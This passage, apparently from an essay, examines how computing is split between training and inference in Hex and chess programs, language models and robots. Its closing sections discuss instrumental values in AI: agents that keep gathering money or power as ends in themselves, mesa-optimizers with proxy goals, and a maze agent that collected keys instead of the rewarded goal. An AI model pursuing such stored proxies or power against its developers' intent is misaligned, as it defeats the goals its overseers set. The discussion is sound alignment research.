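These comparisons show that stored judgement remains valuable, but not how much of it a developer should train into a program. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, directly measured the trade-off between stored judgement and search during play. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved copies at many stages of training and had each pair of copies play 1,024 games. He set the top of the scale of playing strength with a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

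On the largest board, Jones then varied how many positions the trained players could examine for each move, from 1 to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in computing during play, with no loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position. The ease of this substitution surprised him, because he had thought that computing during play took far fewer resources than computing during training. His explanation, on reflection, was that a search during play only has to find one good move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

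Jones's rate allows a rough calculation of the cheapest way to reach a given strength. Let T be the training compute and I the computing for each move. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, equal strength requires:

I = k × T^(−1.18)

The constant k depends on the strength wanted. A player that makes N moves over its lifetime uses T + N × I altogether, and this total is smallest when:

N × I = T / 1.18 ≈ 0.85 × T

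So the developer should use slightly more computing for training than for all the moves combined, whether the program plays ten games or ten million. If N rises a hundredfold, the computing used for training should grow about eightfold, and the computing for each move should fall to a twelfth. The break-even rule predicts this effect of many copies on caching. If all computing becomes cheaper, the proportions stay the same, and the developer can afford a stronger player by increasing both training and search.

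The calculation depends on a rate from one small game. One graphics card could train a perfect player on the 9-by-9 board in under three hours, and the rate can't hold once play is perfect. Training also used search, with 64 positions for each move, so the extra training compute included a lot of search, and the network stored the results. Jones wanted to know whether his findings hold in other games.

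### Networks that look ahead without a search program

Even without search, the network does a good deal of arithmetic on each position, and some of it resembles deliberation, although all of these comparisons treat it as pure stored judgement. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied Leela's network on tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They altered the network's internal activity at particular squares and measured the effect on its choice of move. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts, the effect was unusually large at the squares where pieces would land later in the winning line. Cutting one link that carried this information also made the network much less likely to choose the right move.

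Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network does compare several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

A network's internal look-ahead is less dependable than a search program. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate in one move. Leela's network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to the network overweighting a defensive consideration. A search one move deep would have found the checkmate. Miłosz and colleagues report that in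 other puzzles the network's middle layers find the winning move, but the last layer ranks a safer one above it. When Chessformer failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. Like the chess experts who kept returning to smothered mate, these networks can choose a more familiar kind of move even when they are able to find a better one.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get permanently stuck, provides a clearer case. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that carries its internal activity over from one step to the next. Its developers had not given it a planning procedure, but it formed a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The plan got longer and better during the first few steps of a level. At the start,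 the network often walked in circles, which gave it more computation before it pushed anything. It had learned to do this because training rewarded it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later showed part of how the plan forms. It found internal signals that mark which way a box will go from each square. Learned connections extend the marked paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and obstacles suppress them. The program therefore works out new routes for each level, using a method and some knowledge of how each move changes the board, both stored in its parameters.

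Training puts more than stored answers into a network. Chess programs that play without search are strong partly because of recall and partly because they have learned to do a fixed amount of deliberation internally. So using a lot of computing for training needn't produce an agent that thinks less.

### Whether games favour stored judgement

Games suit caching better than most work does. The rules of chess never change, so a sound judgement of a position doesn't go out of date. A program can play itself millions of times without risk, and every game ends with a clear result to learn from. In the break-even rule, this means e is small and N is enormous. A system that manages a company gets far fewer clear results, and what it learned last year may be wrong now.

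But fixed rules help deliberation at least as much. A chess program can calculate exactly what the board will look like after a move, and it can repeat this for as many turns as it has time for. A planner in business or politics has to guess the effect of each step. If each guess were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten would be right 60 per cent of the time and a chain of twenty 36 per cent. More computing would let the planner build longer chains but wouldn't make them more accurate. So both stored judgement and long deliberation are less reliable outside games, and we can't tell from the game record which loses more reliability.

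Chess programs bear on the argument that experts rely on stored answers because human working memory is small. Every judgement in chess follows from the rules, and developers have spent decades making search faster. If plentiful computing could make learned judgement unnecessary anywhere, it should have done so in chess. Instead, learned judgement has replaced much of what people had supplied to the programs, including opening books and hand-written evaluation. None of these programs has a small working memory, so their developers must have had another reason to use learned judgement, and the number of positions left at the end of any practical search is enough to explain it.

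## How current AI systems divide the work between training and inference

Language models have been able to deliberate at length, as chess programs do, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024. If AI systems need stored answers less than people do because they can deliberate more, then developers who can pay for more thinking per question should spend less on training, and models that think longer should rely less on familiar patterns.

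### What longer reasoning buys

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares more training to giving employees years of extra experience, and more inference to giving them longer for each task. In early results, extra time had steeply diminishing returns, because each further gain of a few points required multiplying the amount of computing again. In one test, it cost about $3,000 to run OpenAI's o3 model on a puzzle that an untrained person could solve for $3.

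Returns from using more tokens still diminish in more recent data. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens that models used to reach them. Among models released in the same half-year, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off, but they haven't consistently gained more or less from each extra token than older models did. The study was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

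A model may use more tokens because it is doing bigger jobs or because it is deliberating more about each one. Suppose it uses 100,000 tokens on a programming job that would take a person an hour, and a million on one that would take ten hours. It is putting the same effort into each hour's worth of work, as a person would. If it uses a million tokens on the one-hour job, perhaps by writing ten solutions and choosing the best, it is deliberating more about the same problem, and only this extra deliberation could replace something the model might have stored.

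Some of the recent progress in AI comes from doing more work at inference. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a 2026 paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, cites estimates that answers to benchmark questions get about five times longer each year in reasoning models and 2.2 times longer in other models. The paper also cites an analysis of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that attributes roughly half of leading models' progress to higher spending on inference.

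Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a rough test of whether extra thinking makes up for weaker training. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the larger one scored higher for any given number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, so thinking longer widened the gap. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use software tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more, so the gap narrowed.

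Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model catches up where the problems are easy enough for it, and the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. In terms of the earlier prediction, G(C), the advantage of good stored judgement, grows with the difficulty of the problems. This evidence comes from only two models at three settings each. The larger model also does about 40 per cent more arithmetic for each token, so comparing the models at equal numbers of tokens slightly favours it.

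### How to split a computing budget

Jones's Hex results gave the mix of training and search that takes the least compute at one exchange rate between the two. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule for finding that mix at any exchange rate. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A developer could then use ten times as much compute for training and a hundredth as much for inference, and performance would stay the same.

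Let T be the computing used for training and I the computing used for all the answers the model will ever give. Training with 1 per cent more computing adds 0.01 × T to the total. It lets the developer cut inference by about 2 per cent, which saves 0.02 × I. The change is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger, so the total is lowest when the two are equal:

0.01 × T = 0.02 × I, so T = 2 × I

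Training should therefore get two thirds of the budget. If one tenfold step of training is worth a tenfold steps of inference, the general rule is:

share for training = a / (a + 1)

Epoch AI checks the trade-off between training and inference with a budget of 300 units. If a developer splits the budget equally, increasing training by 26 per cent and cutting inference by 37 per cent keeps performance the same and reduces the total to 283. If the developer starts with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315.

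Epoch AI takes its exchange rates from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten usually requires somewhat more than ten times as much inference compute. Jones's Hex programs fit that pattern, needing about fifteen times as much.

Ruiloba Portilla gives a newer figure for reasoning models. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. The table applies Epoch AI's rule to this figure and three from the survey.

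| Way of using more inference | Training saved | Extra inference needed | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |
| Longer reasoning on GPQA Diamond | 10-fold | 14-fold (in tokens) | 54% |

The last row overstates the extra computing, because models with more training are usually larger and do more arithmetic per token. If developers follow a common rule and increase model size with the square root of training compute, the larger model does about three times as much arithmetic per token. The less trained model then needs only four or five times as much computing in total, and the best share for training falls to about 40 per cent.

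None of these rates implies that a developer who can spend more on inference should stop investing in training. Epoch AI notes that training or inference should get more than ten times as much as the other only if a is below 0.1 or above 10, far from any measured value. The rule also links the two budgets. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that Google's models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion two years later. A developer whose inference bill grows like that should also train more, so that each answer takes less computing. This stops working once the developer has exhausted the known ways to replace inference with training, and Epoch AI accepts that inference could then dominate.

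### Many attempts by a small model

Training compute is only a rough measure of how much a model stores, because the developer can spend it on a larger model or on more data. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that the best balance between the two changes when a model will make many attempts at each question. They call their method Train-to-Test scaling.

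A well-known rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter. It aims for the best model that a given amount of training compute can produce, and ignores inference. Roberts and colleagues add a fixed inference budget. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts at each question, the two budgets are:

training = 6 × N × D

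inference = 2 × N × k

A model a tenth of the size can therefore make ten times as many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A large model that is right 40 per cent of the time and makes two attempts succeeds on 64 per cent of questions. A model a tenth of its size that is right 10 per cent of the time and makes 20 attempts succeeds on 88 per cent, if every question is equally hard for it. The small model also uses less training compute per token, so the developer can train it on ten times as much data with the same compute.

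Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and compared small, heavily trained models with models sized by the Chinchilla rule. One task was LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. The numbers of tokens and attempts below follow from the two budgets.

| | Heavily trained small model | Best model under the Chinchilla rule |
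|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens | about 115 billion | about 9 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
| Attempts per question | 27 | 2 |
| At least one attempt correct | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The small models won on all eight tasks. They also won after further training on three of the tasks, though sometimes by less.

A developer who plans to use a lot of inference may do best with a model that has far fewer parameters, and so less room for stored knowledge. This supports the view that deliberation can replace storage, but training the smaller model still takes just as much compute because it trains on far more examples.

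The result also depends on being able to recognise a correct answer, because Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any attempt is right. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can use 27 attempts even if 26 are wrong, but a patient can use 27 different diagnoses only if the model has good enough judgement to choose among them.

Developers were already training small models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models take less computing to serve many users. Google trained its Gemma 7B model on about 860 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of new models, relative to the size the rule recommends, has been halving about every 15 months.

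### Turning long reasoning into stored skill

Once a model has worked something out at length, its developer can train it to reach the same result in fewer steps. One method, self-distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The student answers a question normally, while the teacher gets an extra instruction to be concise. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and eventually the model is concise without the instruction. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) describes a version called CRISP, which doesn't require a set of correct answers.

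Other methods differ mainly in where the shorter reasoning comes from. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model shortens a smaller model's reasoning but keeps the smaller model's approach to the problem. ConPress gives a model several questions at once, which makes it reason more briefly about each, and then trains it on that shorter reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that ConPress shortens reasoning by 30 to 60 per cent. As its title suggests, this general kind of training can also make a model worse at reasoning.

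*Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to do without some of its written steps. The trained models used fewer tokens and solved more problems in mathematics and graph colouring. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar problems of the same types, which is evidence that the models hadn't just memorised short solutions to the training problems. They had apparently stored a way of working instead, as people do when practice makes a task automatic.

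Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, store recurring reasoning as text that people can read. The researchers, most of them at Meta, noticed that reasoning models derive the same intermediate results again and again, such as the formula for a geometric series. Their method works as follows:

1. A model solves a problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. It then reviews the solution and looks for steps that would be useful elsewhere.
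3. It gives each step a name and a one-line instruction, such as "systematic counting", which is to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap.
4. When a new problem arrives, a search program finds the relevant procedures and adds them to the model's input.

For the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model extracted 1,457 procedures from 60 past questions and received the 40 most relevant ones with each new question. Reading these procedures takes some computation, but a server can process them once and reuse the results for many questions.

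DatologyAI shortened answers at an earlier stage by choosing concise and correct training data for models that work with images and text. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* calls this amortized inference, following Gershman and Goodman. The table compares the savings.

| Method | Fewer tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shortened by a larger model | 27% | same or better |
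| Named procedures | up to 46% | same or better |
| Concise training data | 98% | 69.1%, against 70.4% |

The last row compares DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote about 30 tokens per answer, with the similar-sized Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote 1,284. DatologyAI's model used 35 times less computing per correct answer. But the models differed in more than their training data, and DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Each model also solved problems that the other missed, so DatologyAI's model had not simply compressed Qwen's reasoning.

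Stored procedures can also lead a model to reason for longer. In another experiment, Didolkar and colleagues had a model make 16 short attempts at a problem, extract procedures from them, and try again. It was up to 10 per cent more accurate than a model that simply criticised and revised its first attempt, but it used more tokens. Its lead grew as the researchers gave both models more tokens. As with chess experts, the stored procedures made further deliberation more productive.

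### Thinking before the question arrives

An AI system can also store results before anyone needs them. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models the background to a problem without the question. The models drew conclusions that seemed useful, wrote them down, and used these notes when the question arrived. An assistant could study a company's code in the same way overnight, before the programmers ask about it.

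With the notes, models needed about a fifth as much computing after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy on modified school and competition problems. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on the school problems and 18 per cent on the competition problems. The notes helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. This is consistent with the break-even rule, because notes on the wrong subject are never used.

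Preparation uses computing too, so Lin and colleagues also measured the total. With ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. They assumed that a token costs ten times as much when someone is waiting for it, because servers that respond quickly use their hardware less efficiently. This assumption strongly affects how soon preparation saves money. For example, notes that take 5,000 tokens to write and save 800 tokens per question recover their cost at the seventh question if all tokens cost the same, but at the first if urgent tokens cost ten times as much.

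When Lin and colleagues allowed the models much more computing after the question, the advantage of having notes disappeared. On the school problems, models without notes then did slightly better, possibly because the notes contained distracting material. The same thing happened when an agent had to work out which files to change in a large program. Among these experiments, these results most clearly support the view that more deliberation makes stored results less valuable. However, the notes were written for one document, and every model still relied on what it had learned in training.

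Keeping text in a model's input takes computation, because the model does a little arithmetic on that text for every later token. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an agent should keep its earlier reasoning. In one example, a model has written 2,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a seven-token answer. Keeping the reasoning takes less computation than deleting it only if the model has fewer than about 500 further tokens to process. If the reasoning led to a 4,000-token command instead, the limit rises to about 290,000, because deleting the reasoning forces the server to process the long command again.

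Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning can raise or lower costs, depending on whether the server can reuse its calculations. For the same recorded work, deletion cost 1.74 times as much as keeping the reasoning when the server could reuse its calculations, and 0.34 times as much when it could reuse nothing. Deletion also lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points on questions that required combining several documents. In a simulated science laboratory, however, it raised the number of tasks one model completed from 3 to 20 out of 88. Saved reasoning can help an agent, but it can also keep the agent following a wrong approach, much as a familiar checkmate distracted chess experts from a shorter one.

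### Robots that can't wait

A robot has much less time for computation than a chatbot. One that makes 20 movements a second and takes new camera images after every five has to choose its next movements every 250 milliseconds. Many recent robots use a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of movements, and running it can take up much of that time.

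*rMuscle* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) speeds up decisions by factory robots that repeat similar tasks at the same workstation. The system, named after muscle memory, compares each decision with one from an earlier run. It recalculates only the parts of the image that have changed most, and uses the earlier run to predict which parts of the network will matter. The robots decided up to 1.29 times faster on a desktop graphics card and 1.42 times faster on a small computer built for robots, and their success rate on physical tasks stayed the same.

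*REFLEX* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stores complete movements instead, so the robot can usually skip most of the network. When a new camera image arrives, the system finds the 16 stored situations most similar to it. It learns from earlier decisions what counts as similar, so it ignores differences that didn't affect the right movement, such as a changed background. It then averages the 16 stored movements, giving more weight to the closest matches, and makes a small correction. The full network takes over at intervals, or when the robot makes less progress than it did in earlier successful runs.

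On a physical robot arm, stored movements supplied 79.3 per cent of the decisions and cut the average delay by a factor of 3.1. In simulations, computing time fell by a factor of 3.3 on average, and success rates were similar. One graphics card could serve about twice as many robots.

The Reflex paper also tested a popular alternative, which resumes a half-finished calculation from a similar earlier decision. This did no better than running fewer steps from scratch, and in one case it lowered the success rate by 13.4 percentage points. Storing a routine that the system could adapt to a new situation was more useful.

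These robots act much like human experts, relying on routines for most decisions and deliberating when something goes wrong. But they have no shortage of memory. Reflex can search 228,160 stored decisions in about 3.6 milliseconds. The robots reuse movements because the full network is slow and they often repeat similar tasks.

### Familiar problems with a changed answer

Developers' choices show what is worth storing, but not how much a model relies on what it has stored when it can reason at length before answering. Researchers can test this by taking a puzzle that appears often in training data and changing a detail so that the usual answer is wrong. A model that works through the puzzle will account for the change, while one that relies on memory will give the usual answer.

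*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) did this with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and models often reproduced the standard solution even when the change had made the puzzle trivial. *BrainBench* (2026) used everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40 per cent on questions with a hidden physical requirement like this, failing to use their stored knowledge that a car wash needs a car.

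*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine leading models on riddles rewritten to remove the trick. The models looked for an inventive answer 82.7 per cent of the time on genuine riddles, and still did so 49.7 per cent of the time on the rewritten ones, where a literal reading gave the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted in the large majority of cases, while each of the other models kept looking for a trick in more than a third. Writing more reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, because a stored habit can lead a model to deliberate for a thousand tokens about a trick that isn't there.

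*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) comes closest to comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. It disguised well-known probability problems without changing their structure, and models that didn't write out their reasoning did worst. This suggests that writing out reasoning makes models rely less on familiar wording, though the models also differed in size and training.

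The same study included an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, staying is better, but several models still recommended switching.

Models that depend on familiar material can also do worse when the material is unfamiliar, besides giving wrong stock answers. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about documents that contained all the necessary information. When the researchers replaced real people and places with fictitious ones, all nine models did worse on questions whose answers changed with the names. On questions whose answers stayed the same, the effect ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 1.5.

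The strongest models of late 2026 may make fewer of these mistakes, but across the tests, reasoning reduces dependence on stored patterns without removing it. A cleaner test would give one model the original and altered versions of the same problems at several levels of reasoning effort. The difference in accuracy between the two versions should shrink towards zero as the model thinks longer if deliberation replaces memory, but much of it should remain if memory also guides which approaches the model considers.

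### Price, delay and volume of use

The price of computing seems to be a weak reason for storing answers. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one collection of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year. If developers stored results mainly because reasoning was expensive, falling prices should make them less interested in shortening it. But they have responded to lower prices by having models reason for longer and by serving many more users. Cheaper computing also leaves the best split between training and inference unchanged, as in Hex.

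How often a system will be used matters more. Ten questions about one document can justify hours of preparation, and a billion questions can justify months of training. Delay is a separate reason to do the work in advance, because a robot with a quarter of a second to decide has no time for long computation, even if computing becomes cheaper.

The pressure to store answers should be weakest for a research problem that is worth days of computing and that nobody will need to solve again. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), comes close to this case. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Like AlphaZero, it uses a neural network to guide its search. The table shows the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computing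 per problem, measured as time on one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | School competitions | International Olympiad | Putnam (university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with learning | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with learning | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about ten percentage points more of the Olympiad problems when its search time increased 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours. To go further, it learns while it works on a problem. It generates many variants of the problem, including simpler and more general versions, and tries to prove them. It then trains its network on the results and uses the improved network on the original problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems this way, taking two to three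 days on each.

Even when it has days to work on a single problem, AlphaProof doesn't rely on search alone. It also stores what it learns from the problem's variants, because the search uses the network thousands of times. In the break-even rule, N is one for the finished proof but very large for the judgement that guides the search. Nobody needs to store the proof for quick recall, and the system could discard what it learned about the problem after solving it.

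AlphaProof also begins each problem with much stored skill. Its general training took about 80,000 chip-days, as much computing as it uses on 160 problems at the highest setting in the table. Hubert and colleagues report that the fully trained network solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, and that earlier versions couldn't match this even with far more steps.

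## What follows for instrumental values in AI systems

Even AI systems that can work on one problem for days rely on stored judgement. A capable agent will probably store judgements about what is worth having as well as which actions are good. Over thousands of training tasks, an agent that manages a company's purchasing may learn that extra money nearly always helps. If it keeps this conclusion but loses the reasons for it, it may keep gathering money when money no longer serves the goal its developers intended.

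Money and influence are the obvious candidates because they help with many different goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that power is also useful for many goals under several formal definitions, though to different degrees. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call it "intrinsification" when an AI system adopts such a means as a permanent objective.

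Nobody knows how likely this is. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists it as one of several possible results of training. Many stand-ins for the intended goal would earn high reward in training, but so would the intended goal itself, and it's unclear why training would produce a stand-in instead.

### Means, ends and cached values

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky calls a value instrumental if it depends entirely on expected consequences, and terminal if it doesn't depend on any further consequences. For example, someone who wants chocolate might put the car keys in their pocket to drive to the supermarket, then take them out again if the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate.

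Yudkowsky also describes an ideal decision-maker that rates each action by the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes. In his example, a sister with pneumonia has a 0.9 chance of living if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. If her life counts as 1 and her death as 0, giving the penicillin is worth 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin has no value of its own in this calculation.

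Instrumental values appear only when the decision-maker takes a shortcut. If B reliably leads to C, a planner who wants C can plan only as far as B. On this account, an instrumental value is a cache, and a planner must sometimes "toss away the cached value" and do the full calculation. People do this easily in daily life. For example, they don't tear off a car's door to get inside.

But Yudkowsky fears that the human brain doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of value, and he thinks people probably don't store the whole history of how they came to value something. Without that history, it is hard to tell which values to throw away.

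Suppose an agent keeps gathering money after money has become useless. It may have an outdated belief about what money can buy, which new information will correct. It may be relying on an old estimate of money's value, which it will correct if it recalculates. Or it may want money for its own sake and have no mistake to correct. An observer can't tell which explanation is right until the agent has both the information and the time to use it.

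### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists test for stored values in animals with outcome devaluation, the method behind the earlier finding that overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. They make the food unappealing while the lever is out of reach, sometimes by letting the animal eat its fill. They then test the animal with the lever but no food, so it can't learn from pressing that the lever now brings something it doesn't want. It can stop only by combining what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the food.

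In the model of Keramati and colleagues, an animal eventually abandons even an overtrained habit if the food stops arriving. Its average reward falls towards zero, so it loses less reward by taking time to think, and it starts deliberating again. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that an agent with time to spare may correct an outdated value by itself.

Long training can make some of an animal's reward-seeking behaviors habitual while others still adjust to the reward's value. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021), mice kept pressing a lever after long training even when the reward had lost its value, but they adjusted how often they licked and checked for food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, adds that many devaluation studies found no habit after extensive training.

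The effect is even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three more experiments, in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had practised for three days cut back on pressing as much as people with less practice.

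Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experimenter hasn't reduced the reward's value enough, a person who still has a reason to act will appear to be acting out of habit. So the evidence that repetition alone produces stale values is fairly good for rats pressing a single lever but weak for people.

### Stored actions and stored goals

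The researchers Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue that habits store actions without storing what the actions are worth. If they are right, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food may not value anything about the lever or the food.

Some evidence from the brain fits this. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) found a signal in mice that strengthens whatever action the animal repeats in response to a sound. That signal alone couldn't teach the mice to seek rewards, but it worked alongside a separate signal that could. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) proposes a similar division, in which a habit system learns to copy the choices of a goal-directed one.

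The difference between storing actions and storing values matters a lot for AI safety. An agent that has stored only actions might keep placing the same pointless orders, but it would be stuck if the order form changed. An agent that has stored a high value for money would look for another way to get money.

People seem to store values for goals as well as actions. Cushman and Morris tested this in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), using a variant of the two-step task. Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe the design in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018). Players chose between two of four actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue place, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, but any action occasionally led to a green place instead.

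Suppose a player chooses action 1, lands in the green place and wins. A planner would ignore this win when choosing the next action, because all four actions are equally likely to lead to green. A player who merely repeats successful actions would favour action 1. But the win also affected how often people later chose action 3, whose only similarity to action 1 is that both usually lead to blue. They had apparently credited the win to the goal of reaching the blue place, although they hadn't reached it in that round.

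Kool and colleagues argue that people need stored values for goals because nobody can evaluate every goal they might pursue. A journalist gets interviews every day, so the habit of aiming for interviews works well, but getting each one takes fresh planning because reaching a president is different from reaching a dissident. This is the closest human parallel to the worry about AI, because the person plans flexibly toward a goal they haven't re-examined. But the goal is still far from a terminal value, since the players didn't come to want the blue place for its own sake and their preferences shifted as the rewards did.

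### Why more computing might help

If an instrumental value is a shortcut, an agent that can easily work out what is useful needs it less. This is a hopeful implication of the argument that AI systems need fewer stored answers than people do.

Much of the debate goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training will produce a system that itself searches for ways to meet a goal, which they call a mesa-optimizer. In their simplified model, training has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spread over N situations that each need a different response. It can spend f(x) of this on building a system that does an amount x of searching in whatever situation it meets. The total effort that goes into each situation is then:

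(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a system that can do 10 units of searching uses 500 of it. With ten situations, ready-made rules provide 100 units for each, while the searching system provides 60 (50 from the remaining 500, plus 10 from searching). With 100 situations, the rules provide 10 units for each, and the searching system provides 15 (5 + 10). Systems that search therefore do better when tasks are varied.

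In Hubinger and colleagues' theory, limits on computing time make search less attractive, because search takes time. But if a system does search, the same limits favour giving it proxies, which are easier goals that stand in for the real one. They describe this as a form of pre-computation, in which training finds in advance what tends to be useful and builds it in as a goal. They compare it to evolution, which gave people a dislike of pain. Without that dislike, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid doing so.

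The theory also predicts that when computing power is plentiful, systems that search are more likely and proxies are less necessary. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that still ends up with a proxy will pursue it better if it can search for longer. Proxies also remain useful to a fast agent, because it can use the time saved on working out what matters to make better plans. Chess programs, for example, used faster hardware to search further ahead while keeping their learned evaluations.

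Some proxies are unrelated to saving effort. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values light and an agent that values pressing the button will behave identically throughout training, so rewarding them for turning on the lamp can't favor one value over the other, however much computing power either agent has.

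### Values may form before computing becomes plentiful

A developer might train an agent on short tasks with little time to reason, and then let customers run it for days. If a stored value was useful during training, the agent will already have it when it gets more time to reason. Similarly, adults who memorized 7 × 8 as children still remember it when they have a calculator.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that kept pursuing a means it had learned to pursue in training. The agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests, and it earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went on collecting keys as if they were the goal. One proposed explanation is that keys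 gave it more frequent successes to learn from than chests did. This explanation, too, has little to do with the effort of deliberation. The experiment didn't vary how much computing the agent had, so it doesn't show whether more thinking would have fixed the problem.

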